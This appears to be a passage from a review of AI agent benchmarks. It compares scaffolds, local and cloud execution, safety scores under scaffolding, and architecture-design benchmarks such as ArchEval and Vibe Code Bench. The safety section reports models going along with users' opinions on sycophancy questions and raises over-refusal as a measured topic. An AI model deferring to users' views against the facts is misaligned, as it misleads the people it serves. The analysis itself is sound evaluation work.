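A good part of the gap seems to reflect the difficulty of writing a correct workflow, which better models and checkers can reduce. Many workflows were invalid, often because a tool call had the wrong arguments or referred incorrectly to an earlier result. When models built the workflow piece by piece, with a checker that rejected invalid pieces, their accuracy rose by 10 points on average, even though they still saw no results. Hiding the inputs from the planner seems to matter less. When Liu and colleagues showed six models the inputs before they planned, the models' average accuracy fell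 by 0.2 points.

The main trade-off is between accuracy and cost. Across three models, step-by-step agents made 23 times as many model calls per procedure and wrote 3.6 times as many tokens per run. A workflow only has to be written once, so it saves more calls each time a company reuses it. For a procedure that runs thousands of times, correcting the workflow by hand may be worthwhile.

### Running agents locally or in the cloud

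When an agent handles private files, privacy matters as well as accuracy and cost. *AgBench* (Han, Saikumar and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of dividing an agent's work between a personal computer and the cloud on 60 tasks. The tools always ran on the computer, but the model could run locally, in the cloud or in both places. In the cloud-led hybrid, a cloud agent directs a local one. In the local-led hybrid, the local agent does the work and asks a cloud agent for advice when needed.

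The table shows results from a workstation with an RTX 5090 graphics card that ran one task at a time. The completion times cover only the 29 tasks that all four versions completed.

| | Local only | Cloud only | Cloud-led hybrid | Local-led hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, of 60 | 35 | 50 | 39 | 44 |
| Complex terminal tasks, of 12 | 4 | 11 | 7 | 9 |
| All other tasks, of 48 | 31 | 39 | 32 | 35 |
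| Mean completion time (minutes) | 7.0 | 2.1 | 15.8 | 6.8 |
| Sensitive items sent to the cloud | 0% | 76% | 71% | 22% |

Complex terminal tasks make up a fifth of the benchmark but account for almost half of the cloud's lead over local execution. Someone who mainly needs help with files and calculations would lose less by running tasks locally. The local model was a compressed version of Qwen3.8-27B and the cloud model was DeepSeek V4 Flash, so the gap doesn't come only from where the model runs. The number of completed tasks varied by up to six in repeat runs, so the difference between the two hybrids could be due to chance.

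The hybrids differ more clearly in privacy. A cloud agent that directs the work needs to see most of the files, whereas a local agent in that role can finish some tasks without consulting the cloud. Sending less to the cloud doesn't necessarily save money. The local-led hybrid sent less than half as many input tokens to the cloud as the cloud-only agent, but its cloud bill was higher because less of its input qualified for the discount on repeated text and its cloud model wrote 30% more.

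Running eight tasks at once on the same workstation reduced the local agent's completed tasks from 35 to 12, mostly because the tasks competed for the same memory. The cloud-only agent's completed tasks fell only from 50 to 48. In the local-led hybrid, 43 of 60 tasks ended because the local model ran out of memory for context. Many of them probably failed before the agent could send anything to the cloud, so the fall in the hybrid's data exposure from 22% to zero may not reflect better privacy.

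## Why the same scaffold helps one model and hurts another

The best scaffold also depends on the model that runs inside it. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks, with three attempts at each of 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2). The scaffolds were ReAct, plan-then-execute and a reviewer scaffold. In the reviewer scaffold, the model plans, acts and rates its own answer, and starts another round if the rating is poor.

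The table shows the percentage of Level 2 attempts that each model got right, leaving out attempts that a software fault cut short.

| Model | ReAct | Reviewer | Plan-then-execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

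Opus has the largest gap, at 28 points, but the fairest comparison is between the last two columns, because those scaffolds have the same tools. Switching from the reviewer scaffold to plan-then-execute lowers Haiku's score by 26 points (95% interval 17 to 36) and raises Gemini's by 11 (4 to 19). The other three models' scores change by less than 5 points, which could be chance. A developer who tested both scaffolds only with Haiku would choose the one that scores lower with Gemini.

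Starace doesn't establish why. One possibility is that Haiku stops too early when nothing checks its answer. It made 4.4 tool calls per question in plan-then-execute, compared with 29.9 in ReAct. Gemini made 10 in plan-then-execute. But Haiku made only 6.4 calls in the reviewer scaffold, where it did best, so stopping early can't be the whole explanation.

Another possibility is that the reviewer helps models recover from errors. When models ran into a tool error at Level 2, they still got the right answer 57% of the time in the reviewer scaffold and 38% in ReAct. But these are averages over models, and the 57% counts Haiku's one recovery from one error as 100%. For the three models with more than one error in the reviewer scaffold, the averages are 43% with the reviewer and 40% in ReAct.

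### Testing the interaction

Starace used a mixed-effects logistic regression to test whether the effect of the scaffold differs between models:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β_0 + scaffold + model + scaffold × model + level + u_q

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, and u_q adjusts for the difficulty of question q. With three scaffolds and five models, the scaffold × model interaction has 2 × 4 = 8 terms. The test compares how well the regression fits with and without these terms. If each scaffold had the same effect on every model, the test statistic would be around 8 and would exceed 26 less than once in a thousand times. It was 83 when the faulty attempts were counted as failures and 122 when they were excluded.

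The regression probably overstates the certainty because it treats a model's three attempts at a question in the same scaffold as independent after accounting for the question's difficulty. But even a third of 83 would be significant.

### Unequal tools and a software fault

The test doesn't show whether the scaffolds' structure or their tools caused the effect to vary by model. Models used a web browser in ReAct, but a search tool and a text editor in the other two scaffolds. The search tool also differed between models, because it used each provider's own search service where one was available. The reviewer scaffold beat ReAct by 19 to 28 points with the three Claude models, but only by 6 points with Gemini and 2 with GPT-5.5. Starace concludes that the reviewer scaffold's benefit depends on the model's family, but the Claude models may instead have been worse at operating the browser or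 gained more from their search service.

The software fault affected the same comparison. Partway through the study, Anthropic's service began returning an error code that its own software library didn't recognise. The error ended 314 attempts, all by Claude models in the two scaffolds with the search tool.

Opus's true gap at Level 2 is probably between 14 points, the result when these attempts count as failures, and 28 points, the result when they are excluded. The error occurred when a model tried to open a web page whose address the software had already removed from its context, which happens mainly in long attempts. Long attempts are more likely on hard questions, so excluding the faulty attempts leaves easier questions for the reviewer scaffold but not for ReAct. At Level 1, how these attempts are counted also changes which scaffold is best for Opus. ReAct leads plan-then-execute by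 13 points if they count as failures, but all three scaffolds are within 3 points of one another if they are excluded.

The contrast between Haiku and Gemini is more reliable. Counting the faulty attempts as failures reduces Haiku's 26-point gap to 20, and the fault didn't affect Gemini.

### The predictions that failed

Starace registered four predictions before collecting the data. The first was that the choice of scaffold would change at least one model's Level 1 score by 10 points or more. This held, as Haiku's score changed by 23 points. Another was that the reviewer scaffold would beat ReAct at Level 2 but not at Level 1. This held only for the Claude models, and only partly for Sonnet.

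Starace also predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold, but rejected this because the gap between the best and worst scaffold at Level 2 was 26 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus. But the worst scaffold for Sonnet and Opus was ReAct, which had different tools. Between the two scaffolds with the same tools, the gap shrank as predicted, from 26 points for Haiku to 4 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus. Gemini's 11-point gap doesn't fit the prediction, so I would call the prediction undecided rather than refuted.

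The most instructive failure was the prediction that planning first would help on questions that come with a file, such as a spreadsheet or a PDF. The idea is plausible, since a model can often work out in advance how to open a file, find the relevant part and calculate the answer. There were 16 such questions, six at Level 1 and ten at Level 2. For each model and level, Starace calculated

(gain from planning with a file) − (gain from planning without a file)

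where the gain is the plan-then-execute score minus the ReAct score. A positive result would support the prediction. With the faulty attempts excluded, none of the ten results was clearly positive and four were clearly negative.

However, the negative results don't show that planning hurts. Starace's figures imply that Gemini got 30 of 30 attempts right on the Level 2 file questions with ReAct, and 29 of 30 with planning. On the other Level 2 questions, planning raised its accuracy from 65% to 85%. Gemini's result of −23 points is the difference between these two changes, and most of it comes from the gain on the other questions. GPT-5.5 also had a perfect score on the file questions with ReAct, so planning couldn't have improved it. Haiku did so badly with documents that we can learn little about planning from its results.

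Sonnet and Opus gave no clear result in either direction. This study therefore doesn't support choosing plan-then-execute for file work, although the idea is plausible. A fair test would need many more file questions and models that get some but not all of them right.

Starace also switched off extended reasoning for all five models to limit costs, contrary to the registered plan. A model that reasons at length before acting may gain less from a separate planning step, so the gaps could differ in ordinary use.

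### Safety scores inside a scaffold

Scaffolds can also change how safe a model appears to be. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) scored 60,112 answers from six models, tested with no scaffold and in three scaffolds. The questions came from BBQ (social bias), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), XSTest and OR-Bench (whether a model refuses harmful requests but not harmless ones), and a set of sycophancy questions (whether it goes along with the user's opinions).

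| Set-up | How it works | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| No scaffold | The model answers in one call | 75.9% |
| ReAct | The model can use a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad | 75.1% |
| Critic | A second copy of the model reviews the answer, which the first can revise once | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question into parts, answers them separately and combines the results | 68.6% |

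Gringras had decided in advance to treat an average effect within 2 points of zero as negligible, and the effects of ReAct and the critic both fell within that range. But ReAct had little chance to change the results, because the questions didn't require tools and the models used one in only 24% of the ReAct attempts. In the rest, the scaffold made just one call to the model, as if there were no scaffold.

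The critic's average effect is small, but it moved accuracy in opposite directions on different benchmarks. It raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 83.5% to 87.6%. On BBQ questions whose answer is in the passage, it lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9%, apparently because it made the models too likely to respond that the answer couldn't be determined.

The wording of a reviewer's instructions can produce such effects even when the scaffold's structure stays the same. Gringras tested several versions of a four-call sequence that differed only in their instructions. Forceful instructions to look for bias lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, by 2 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 22 for Mistral Large 2. Forceful instructions to look for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA accuracy in all six, by up to 19 points. With minimal instructions, BBQ accuracy changed by less than 4 points. The measured effect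 of a critic scaffold therefore depends partly on its prompt.

### How map-reduce changed the task

Map-reduce lost the most on TruthfulQA and BBQ, where the model has to choose from a list of answers. When the models split a question into parts, they usually left the list out. In a sample of recorded runs, 75 of 150 original questions contained answer options, but only 8 of the 423 sub-questions did. The model answered each sub-question in a separate call that didn't include the original question. In a final call that did include the list, the model then had to choose an option based on these open-ended answers.

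This matters most when the right choice is "can't be determined", since a model that isn't given this option may guess. On BBQ questions with too little information to answer, DeepSeek V3.2 gave a biased answer 2.7% of the time without a scaffold and 28.9% of the time with map-reduce.

To test this explanation, Gringras added the options to every sub-question and ran five of the models on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. The table shows the number of safe or correct answers.

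| Model | No scaffold | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

The missing options seem to explain most of the loss for three of the models, but none of it for Llama. The new prompts also told the model to take the options into account, so the test doesn't fully isolate the effect of the missing options. Still, it is good evidence that much of the apparent loss of safety came from asking the models a different question.

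Some of Opus's loss with map-reduce also came from scoring. Gringras counted an answer as unsafe when the scoring software couldn't read it, and Opus gave more unreadable answers with map-reduce. Excluding them reduces its loss on the multiple-choice benchmarks from 14.7 to 10.7 points.

### Opposite effects on the same questions

On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the average score by only 0.4 points. The table shows the percentage of answers that resisted the user's opinion. The last two columns split the map-reduce answers by whether any sub-question mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions.

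| Model | No scaffold | Map-reduce | Change | Views not mentioned | Views mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 | −16.8 | 46.0 | 18.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 30.4 | −4.2 | 34.8 | 27.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 33.4 | +1.2 | 35.0 | 29.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 | 47.0 | 42.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 29.8 | +18.8 | 35.8 | 12.4 |
| All five | 33.8 | 34.2 | +0.4 | 39.7 | 25.4 |

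Each model answered about 500 questions, so chance can't explain Opus's loss of 16.8 points or Llama's gain of 18.8. These changes nearly cancel out, so the average is close to zero and is of almost no use to someone deploying either model.

The last two columns suggest a possible reason. A model can't defer to views it doesn't see, and Llama's sub-questions left out the user's views for about three quarters of the questions. Llama was far more independent on those. Opus's sub-questions mentioned the user's views for half of the questions, and on those Opus mostly agreed with the user. But the two columns cover different questions, and the user's views may be harder to leave out of questions that invite agreement. Gringras didn't run the test with restored options on this benchmark, so missing options could also have contributed.

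### Can one safety score rank the models?

If scaffolds and benchmarks affect models differently, a model's average safety score depends on which ones the tester happened to choose. Gringras measured this dependence with a generalizability coefficient:

G = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_ms / 4 + σ²_mb / 4 + σ²_r / 16)

σ²_m is the variance of the models' true averages over all scaffolds and benchmarks of this kind. The terms σ²_ms and σ²_mb are the variances of the interactions of model with scaffold and model with benchmark, and σ²_r is the remaining variance. The divisors are there because the average covers four set-ups (the three scaffolds and no scaffold) and four benchmarks, or 16 combinations. G is close to 1 if a new selection of scaffolds and benchmarks would rank the models in much the same way, and 0 if the average says nothing about how they would do on a new selection.

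The estimate of G was 0.251, so only about a quarter of the variance in the models' averages reflects lasting differences between them. Gringras puts the variance from those differences, σ²_m, at about 0.00069, a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. The other sources of variance must then add up to a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, so a model with a 5-point lead could easily fall behind on other benchmarks. Most of this other variance comes from the interaction between model and benchmark. Gringras estimates that G would rise to 0.51 with 8 set-ups and 12 benchmarks.

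However, the 95% interval for G runs from 0 to 0.879, because the estimate comes from only five models (Gemini had no valid sycophancy results). Without the sycophancy benchmark, G is 0.58, and a method that can include Gemini gives 0.37. The average could therefore be nearly useless or quite reliable. Gringras concludes that nobody should decide whether to deploy a model based on such a score, which seems right as long as the interval is this wide.

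### Crossed and nested designs

Gringras ran every scaffold with every model on every benchmark. This crossed design lets researchers separate the effect of the scaffold from the effect of the benchmark. In a nested design, each scaffold runs on only one benchmark, so a high score could mean that the scaffold is good or that the benchmark is easy, and there is no way to tell which without results from other scaffolds on the same benchmark.

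Most scaffolds in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* are nested in this way because their designers built them for one kind of work. SWE-Agent, for example, has special commands for editing code, which would be little help in applying filters on a shopping site. Using such scaffolds gives each benchmark a strong entry but makes it hard to compare scaffolds across benchmarks, so the organisers also built a general-purpose scaffold and ran it on three of the nine benchmarks. The specialised scaffold was more accurate in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which involves reproducing scientific results, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of these 24 comparisons.

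A specialised scaffold can also score well because its prompt contains examples from the benchmark. The organisers had to discard one built for customer service after finding such examples in its prompt.

The Online Mind2Web benchmark had two specialised scaffolds for using websites. Claude models did better with Browser-Use, which controls a browser through software, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots. The choice of scaffold also affects cost. Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost $1,577, compared with $171 for GPT-5 in SeeAct, and their accuracy differed by only two points.

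In the post *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed later leaderboard data on 18 models. On ScienceAgentBench, a scaffold that lets the model debug its own code made every model they compared cheaper and more accurate. On GAIA, switching from the general-purpose scaffold to a specialised one helped some models and hurt others. They suggest that developers may train a model and a scaffold to work together, as Anthropic could do with Claude and its coding agent, Claude Code. Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, but the leaderboard data can't show that joint training was the reason.

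### Why scaffolds explain 0.5% of the variance in one study and more than models do in another

Gundlach and colleagues found that scaffolds explain more of the variation in performance than models do. Gringras found that scaffolds explain only 0.5%:

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Model × benchmark | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Scaffold × benchmark | 1.5% |
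| Model × scaffold | 0.5% |
| Scaffold | 0.5% |
| Everything else | 77.6% |

Part of the explanation is that the two studies analysed different outcomes. Gringras analysed individual answers, each either safe or unsafe, and most of the variation between them comes from the questions and chance. With 74% of answers safe overall, the variance of a single answer is 0.74 × 0.26, or about 0.19. The variance of the four set-ups' averages (75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%) is about 0.0009, a little under 0.5% of that, even with a 7-point drop from one scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues analysed each system's accuracy on a whole benchmark, which averages out most of the variation between questions.

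The regression first predicts log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)) from the benchmark and the logarithm of the price, with an adjusted R² of 0.519. Adding the scaffolds then improved the fit more than adding the models did. But better models tend to cost more, so controlling for price had already removed part of the models' effect. The result therefore applies only to performance at a given price.

The nested design gives scaffolds a further advantage. Most scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so the regression in effect estimates how well each scaffold suits that benchmark, while each model gets a single estimate for all benchmarks. Treating Gringras's data the same way would mean adding the scaffold × benchmark share to the scaffold share. The total would be 2.0%, compared with 1.5% for models, so scaffolds would have the larger share in that study too. If models also got a separate estimate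 for each benchmark, their share would be 3.4%, again larger than that of scaffolds.

Much of the conflict therefore comes from differences in calculation, as it did between the coding studies by Bulut and by Zhang and colleagues. Differences between the tasks probably also contribute. Most of Gringras's questions can be answered in one reply, whereas an agent on the leaderboard often has to browse websites or run code, and the scaffold determines how well it can do so.

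### Rankings and absolute scores

Changing the scaffold can also change how models rank. On GAIA, Gundlach and colleagues found a Kendall's tau of 0.17 between the rankings in two scaffolds, so only about 58% of pairs of models kept their order. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, the order was largely the same. On CORE-Bench Hard, the correlation between the rankings in a specialised scaffold and in Claude Code was negative. This last result is weaker evidence because the benchmark has only 45 tasks and the Claude Code runs used only Claude models, so small differences could easily reverse the order.

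In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) sought to save money by running only some of a benchmark's tasks and using the results to predict scores on the whole benchmark. In data from eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, rankings held up better than absolute scores when the scaffold changed. This doesn't contradict the GAIA result, because Ndzomga didn't test whether models keep their order from one scaffold to another.

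To test the method on an unfamiliar scaffold, Ndzomga set aside all the agents that used it, used the other agents to choose tasks and fit a formula, and then predicted the full scores of the agents set aside. With the best way of choosing tasks, the predictions put at least 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. The predicted scores were less accurate than when Ndzomga set aside one agent at a time, with an R² of 0.65 compared with 0.90. As with Kim and colleagues' regression, predictions can get the order right even when the scores are wrong.

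The drop in R² may have little to do with scaffolds, however. When Ndzomga set aside a random fifth of the agents instead, R² fell further, to 0.54. The agreement between rankings is also partly automatic, because the chosen tasks are part of the benchmark whose ranking they predict.

Ndzomga recommends using only tasks that 30% to 70% of past attempts solved, a filter that cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70%. A task's information about general ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts that succeed, so it is highest when half of attempts succeed and zero when all or none do. The filter is a sensible way to rank agents with fewer tasks, but a poor way to look for differences between scaffolds. One of the benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0, had agents in 23 scaffolds. A task that only one of those scaffolds could handle would probably have a success rate well below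 30%, so the filter would remove it.

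## Benchmarks that ask an AI system to make architectural choices

Some benchmarks test whether an AI agent can design a processor or a software system well. In an ordinary coding test such as SWE-bench, the agent fixes a bug and the project's own tests show whether the fix works. A design task has many workable answers, each with drawbacks. For example, an online shop built as one program is simple to write and run. Splitting it into separate services lets developers expand the busy parts independently, but adds more parts that can fail.

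*Toward Engineering AGI* (2025), a benchmark of engineering design, gives the example of a controller that keeps a stirred tank at the right temperature. Infinitely many controllers would meet the requirements, so the benchmark simulates each design and checks how it performs instead of comparing it with a reference answer.

Domain scores are also harder to interpret in design tasks. An agent with a low score may lack knowledge of the domain, or it may default to a design that suits other domains better.

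### One ArchEval task from prompt to score

ArchEval, by Wang and colleagues, runs its 20 hardware design tasks on eight simulators. Each task has a baseline design, and the score is

agent's result / baseline's result, if higher results are better

baseline's result / agent's result, if lower results are better

In one task, an agent writes the rule for discarding data from a processor's cache. The cache has 2,048 sets of 16 entries, and the rule may use only 256 bytes of memory, or one bit per set. The agent submits C++ code. A checker counts the bits the code stores, and a simulator then runs the code on recordings of six program runs. The baseline is LRU, a standard rule that discards the entry that has gone unused the longest.

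Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite calculated the memory limit correctly and wrote a rule that stores one bit per set. The processor completed 0.354 instructions per clock cycle with this rule and 0.3747 with LRU, so the score was 0.354 / 0.3747, or 0.94.

The score only measures speed, so it may underrate this design. To follow LRU exactly, a cache has to store the order in which it last used the 16 entries in each set. There are 16! possible orders, so this takes at least 45 bits per set. A design that loses 6% of the speed but uses a small fraction of that memory could be a good trade.

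### Removing the simulator

Wang and colleagues ran every task at three levels of support. At L1, the agent has the full harness and can submit up to five or ten designs, depending on the task, and see how each performs. At L2, it gets the simulator's source code but has to set up its own experiments, and the first valid official result ends the session. At L3, it gets only a description of the workload and has to predict its design's performance before submitting it.

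The table shows the geometric mean of each agent's valid scores and, in brackets, the share of tasks on which the agent beat the baseline. GPT-5.5 ran in Codex, and the other models ran in a simpler scaffold.

| Agent | Full harness (L1) | Source code (L2) | No simulator (L3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.74 (85%) | 1.88 (95%) | 1.21 (65%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.68 (85%) | 1.90 (85%) | 0.61 (25%) |
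| Gemma 4 31B | 1.75 (85%) | 1.32 (60%) | 0.72 (35%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.00 (60%) | 0.73 (35%) | 0.45 (30%) |

Feedback lets an agent abandon a bad idea. In one L1 task, GPT-5.5 had to speed up communication between eight processors connected in a ring. The starting design took 15,775 clock cycles. GPT-5.5 tried an algorithm with fewer steps, but it took 64,772 cycles because the data had to travel farther. GPT-5.5 then went back to the original algorithm and split the data into pieces that could travel at the same time. This version took 10,188 cycles.

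An agent can do even better with the source code if it builds its own experiments. On a task about chips that calculate inside their memory, GPT-5.5 only matched the baseline at L1, but at L2 it wrote a script to try many configurations and scored 18.75. This one result explains why its L2 average is higher than its L1 average. If it had scored 1 on that task, its L2 average would have been about 1.6.

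Without a simulator, the agents were overconfident. Of the 80 designs they submitted at L3, 56 ran and met all the limits. But 31 of those were worse than the baseline, including 19 that the agents had predicted would be better.

### ArchEval results by domain

Wang and colleagues publish scores for each task only at L3. The table shows their averages by domain, with the system domain split into its communication tasks and its single cache task. An asterisk marks an average that leaves out one failed design.

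| Domain | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemma 4 31B | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor cores | 6 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9* | 0.9 |
| System: communication | 5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| System: caches | 1 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.7 | Failed |
| Memory | 2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.4* | 1.2 |
| Accelerators | 4 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Computing in memory | 2 | 2.2 | Both failed | 1.8* | Both failed |

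Each agent attempted each task only once, so the small differences in score mean little. Some of the large differences depend more on the baseline than on the agent. Three of the four accelerator tasks differ only in the size of the chip's processing arrays. All four agents scored between 2.0 and 2.3 with the smallest arrays and between 0.7 and 0.8 with the largest, so these tasks are almost no help in judging which agent suits which domain.

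The communication tasks separate the agents and strongly affect the averages. Without them, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemma would both average about 1.3, compared with 1.4 for GPT-5.5. Wang and colleagues' finding that only GPT-5.5 stays above the baseline at L3 therefore depends heavily on these five of the 20 tasks. GPT-5.5 still has the best record on the other 15. None of its designs failed, and it beat the baseline on ten tasks, compared with five or six for each of the other agents.

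### How a weighted score can reward a habit

The communication tasks cover different ways of sharing data between processors, such as collecting it all (all-gather) or adding it up (all-reduce). GPT-5.5 chose different algorithms for different tasks. Gemma and both Gemini models always chose a ring algorithm, in which each processor passes data to its neighbour.

| Task | GPT-5.5's algorithm | Score | Gemma's algorithm | Score |
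|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-reduce | Direct | 3.29 | Ring | 0.16 |
| All-gather | Halving-doubling | 0.15 | Ring | 1.79 |
| Reduce-scatter | Ring | 0.65 | Ring | 0.16 |
| All-to-all, 8 processors | Direct | 1.00 | Ring | 0.05 |
| All-to-all, 16 processors | Direct | 1.30 | Ring | 0.08 |
| Geometric mean | | 0.84 | | 0.18 |

GPT-5.5 wins easily when all tasks have equal weight. But if all-gather had 60% of the weight and the other tasks 10% each, Gemma would win by 0.57 to 0.35, even though it submitted the same algorithm every time. A benchmark made up mostly of all-gather tasks would therefore make Gemma appear to be good at choosing algorithms.

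Wang and colleagues write that GPT-5.5 chose a suitable algorithm for each workload, but its score of 0.15 on all-gather makes that doubtful. Settings other than the algorithm also affect the score. Both Gemini models used a ring for all-gather, as Gemma did, but scored 0.15, so Gemma's other settings must have made the difference.

Coding agents may have similar habits. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) examines whether they favour popular software frameworks, partly through tasks whose options have different trade-offs. An agent that always picks the most popular framework could do well on a benchmark of ordinary websites and badly on one of specialised systems. Listing each agent's choices beside its scores, as Wang and colleagues did for the communication tasks, makes such habits easy to spot.

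### ArchBench and software architecture

Adnan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *ArchBench*, brought together five software architecture tasks from earlier studies.

| Task | Data | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Write a record of a design decision and the reasons for it | 1,000 documents | Similarity to the original text |
| Write functions that run on demand in the cloud | 10 functions | Tests passed, similarity of code, complexity |
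| Write services for connected devices | Task descriptions | Similarity of code |
| Match parts of a documented architecture to code files | 5 projects | Correct and missed matches |
| Write small services that form part of a larger system | 12 services | Tests passed, length, complexity |

Only the first task directly requires an architectural decision, and its measures are poorly suited to judging one. Some measures count words or phrases shared with the original record. Suppose the original decision was "Give each service its own database". The answer "Give each service the same database" has four of its six words in common with the original but means the opposite. "Split the storage up by service" shares only one word but means much the same. ArchBench also uses BERTScore, which compares meaning as well as wording, but a good decision that differs from the original could still get a low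 score.

Adnan and colleagues acknowledge that text similarity may not fully capture architectural quality, and that passing tests shows that code works but not that it is well designed. A service could pass every test and still be very hard to change. ArchBench also can't yet profile each model consistently across the five tasks, because three still show results from the original studies.

*SAKE* (2026) tests models' knowledge of software architecture and explicitly excludes open-ended design decisions. This makes it easier to score, but a model might correctly describe what a design pattern does and still use it in the wrong situation.

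### Platforms that build whole applications

*From Prompt to Product* (Ortiz, Hill and colleagues, 2025) compared three platforms that turn a written description into a web application. Replit, Bolt and Firebase Studio each received the same 96 prompts from six domains, including healthcare, law and education. People then tried the applications in pairs and chose the one they found easier to use. Firebase won 42.5% of its comparisons, Bolt 31.7% and Replit 26.0%. These figures exclude the 46% of comparisons in which at least one application didn't load, so they are weak evidence of which platform is most reliable.

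In a separate analysis of ratings for individual applications, Ortiz and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of each prompt. But they estimated only one effect per platform across all six domains, so the analysis can't show whether a platform is better at healthcare than at education. Their data has about 60 comparisons per domain for each pair of platforms, which should be enough for a rough check.

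*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) describes how a global bank compared ten agent platforms on credit risk, document search and process automation. A panel watched demonstrations and rated each platform on nine capabilities from 1 to 10. Letta came fifth overall but first in memory, which looks like a specialist strength.

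However, eight of the nine ratings had a correlation of at least 0.93 with the total. Ali and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which a polished demonstration raises every rating. The platforms stayed in the same three tiers when the weights changed, but this is weak support for the tiers, because changing the weights can't make much difference when the ratings rise and fall together. The suspected halo effect also makes it hard to interpret Microsoft's ratings, which hardly varied across the three kinds of work. Its platform may have suited all three equally, or the panel may have repeated its overall impression.

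*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer domain scores, although it compares models in a single scaffold instead of complete platforms. Each model built 50 web applications, and an automated browser agent tested whether users could complete tasks such as creating an account and posting a message. The table shows the percentage of these tests passed.

| Type of application | Applications | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mean of 16 models |
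|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 12 | 76.9 | 56.6 | 43.0 |
| For a new business | 22 | 62.5 | 63.1 | 29.9 |
| Internal company tool | 16 | 49.4 | 50.7 | 18.6 |
| All | 50 | 61.8 | 57.6 | 29.5 |

GPT-5.3-Codex's overall lead comes entirely from the 12 personal applications. On the other 38, Opus leads by about a point. Company tools are harder for the models in general, with a mean score 24 points lower than for personal applications. GPT-5.3-Codex scores 28 points lower on company tools, so most of its decline probably reflects this difficulty. Opus scores only 6 points lower, which is unusual but could be chance, because with 12 applications the two models' scores each have a standard error of around 9 points.

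Tran and colleagues didn't test whether particular models suit particular domains. They also required every model to use the same web framework and database software, because the applications would otherwise have been too varied to test consistently. This makes the scores easier to compare, but it removes some of the most important architectural choices.

*WebCraftBench* (2026) covers 369 requests and 17 models, and no model leads on every measure. It ran GPT models in Codex and the others in Claude Code, so a gap between a GPT model and a non-GPT model could come from the model or the scaffold. *EvoWeb* (2026) has 32 applications of 16 types, but seven types have only one application each, so a model's score on email clients, for example, would depend on a single application.

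### Scoring when there is no single right answer

A simulator can measure even an unusual design, but someone still has to choose what it measures, and that choice can settle a trade-off in advance. Three of ArchEval's tasks use the energy-delay product, which multiplies the energy a chip uses by the time it takes. A chip that uses half as much energy as another but takes twice as long gets the same score, which might be fine for a remote sensor but not for a car's emergency braking.

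Expert rubrics can cover qualities that are hard to simulate. *D2K-Bench* (2026) tests designs for GPU programs. A model judge scores the algorithm, data flow and low-level optimisations against criteria specific to each task. It gives equal credit to a design that differs from the expert's but achieves the same purpose, and it must support its scores with exact quotations from the design. The judge isn't given the program's measured speed, so a good result can't influence the scores.

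This should be fairer to unconventional designs than comparing texts, although model judges also make errors and may be biased when judging their own designs. In ArchEval, Gemma judged which designs were novel, including its own. It rated only one of the 72 designs as novel, GPT-5.5's L3 rule for the cache task, which scored 0.91.

*Benchmarking Requirement-to-Architecture Generation with Hybrid Evaluation* (2026) argues for separate scores for validity, structure, meaning and supporting evidence, which lets users decide how much each one matters.

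Another option is to ask for a set of designs with different trade-offs. One design dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The undominated designs form the Pareto front. Suppose the front has three chips, with delay and energy on scales where lower is better:

| Chip | Delay | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.10 |

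B is a reasonable compromise, but it never has the lowest weighted average of delay and energy. B always scores 0.55, while at least one of A and C scores 0.50 or less whatever the weights. An agent that aimed for the lowest weighted average would therefore never submit B.

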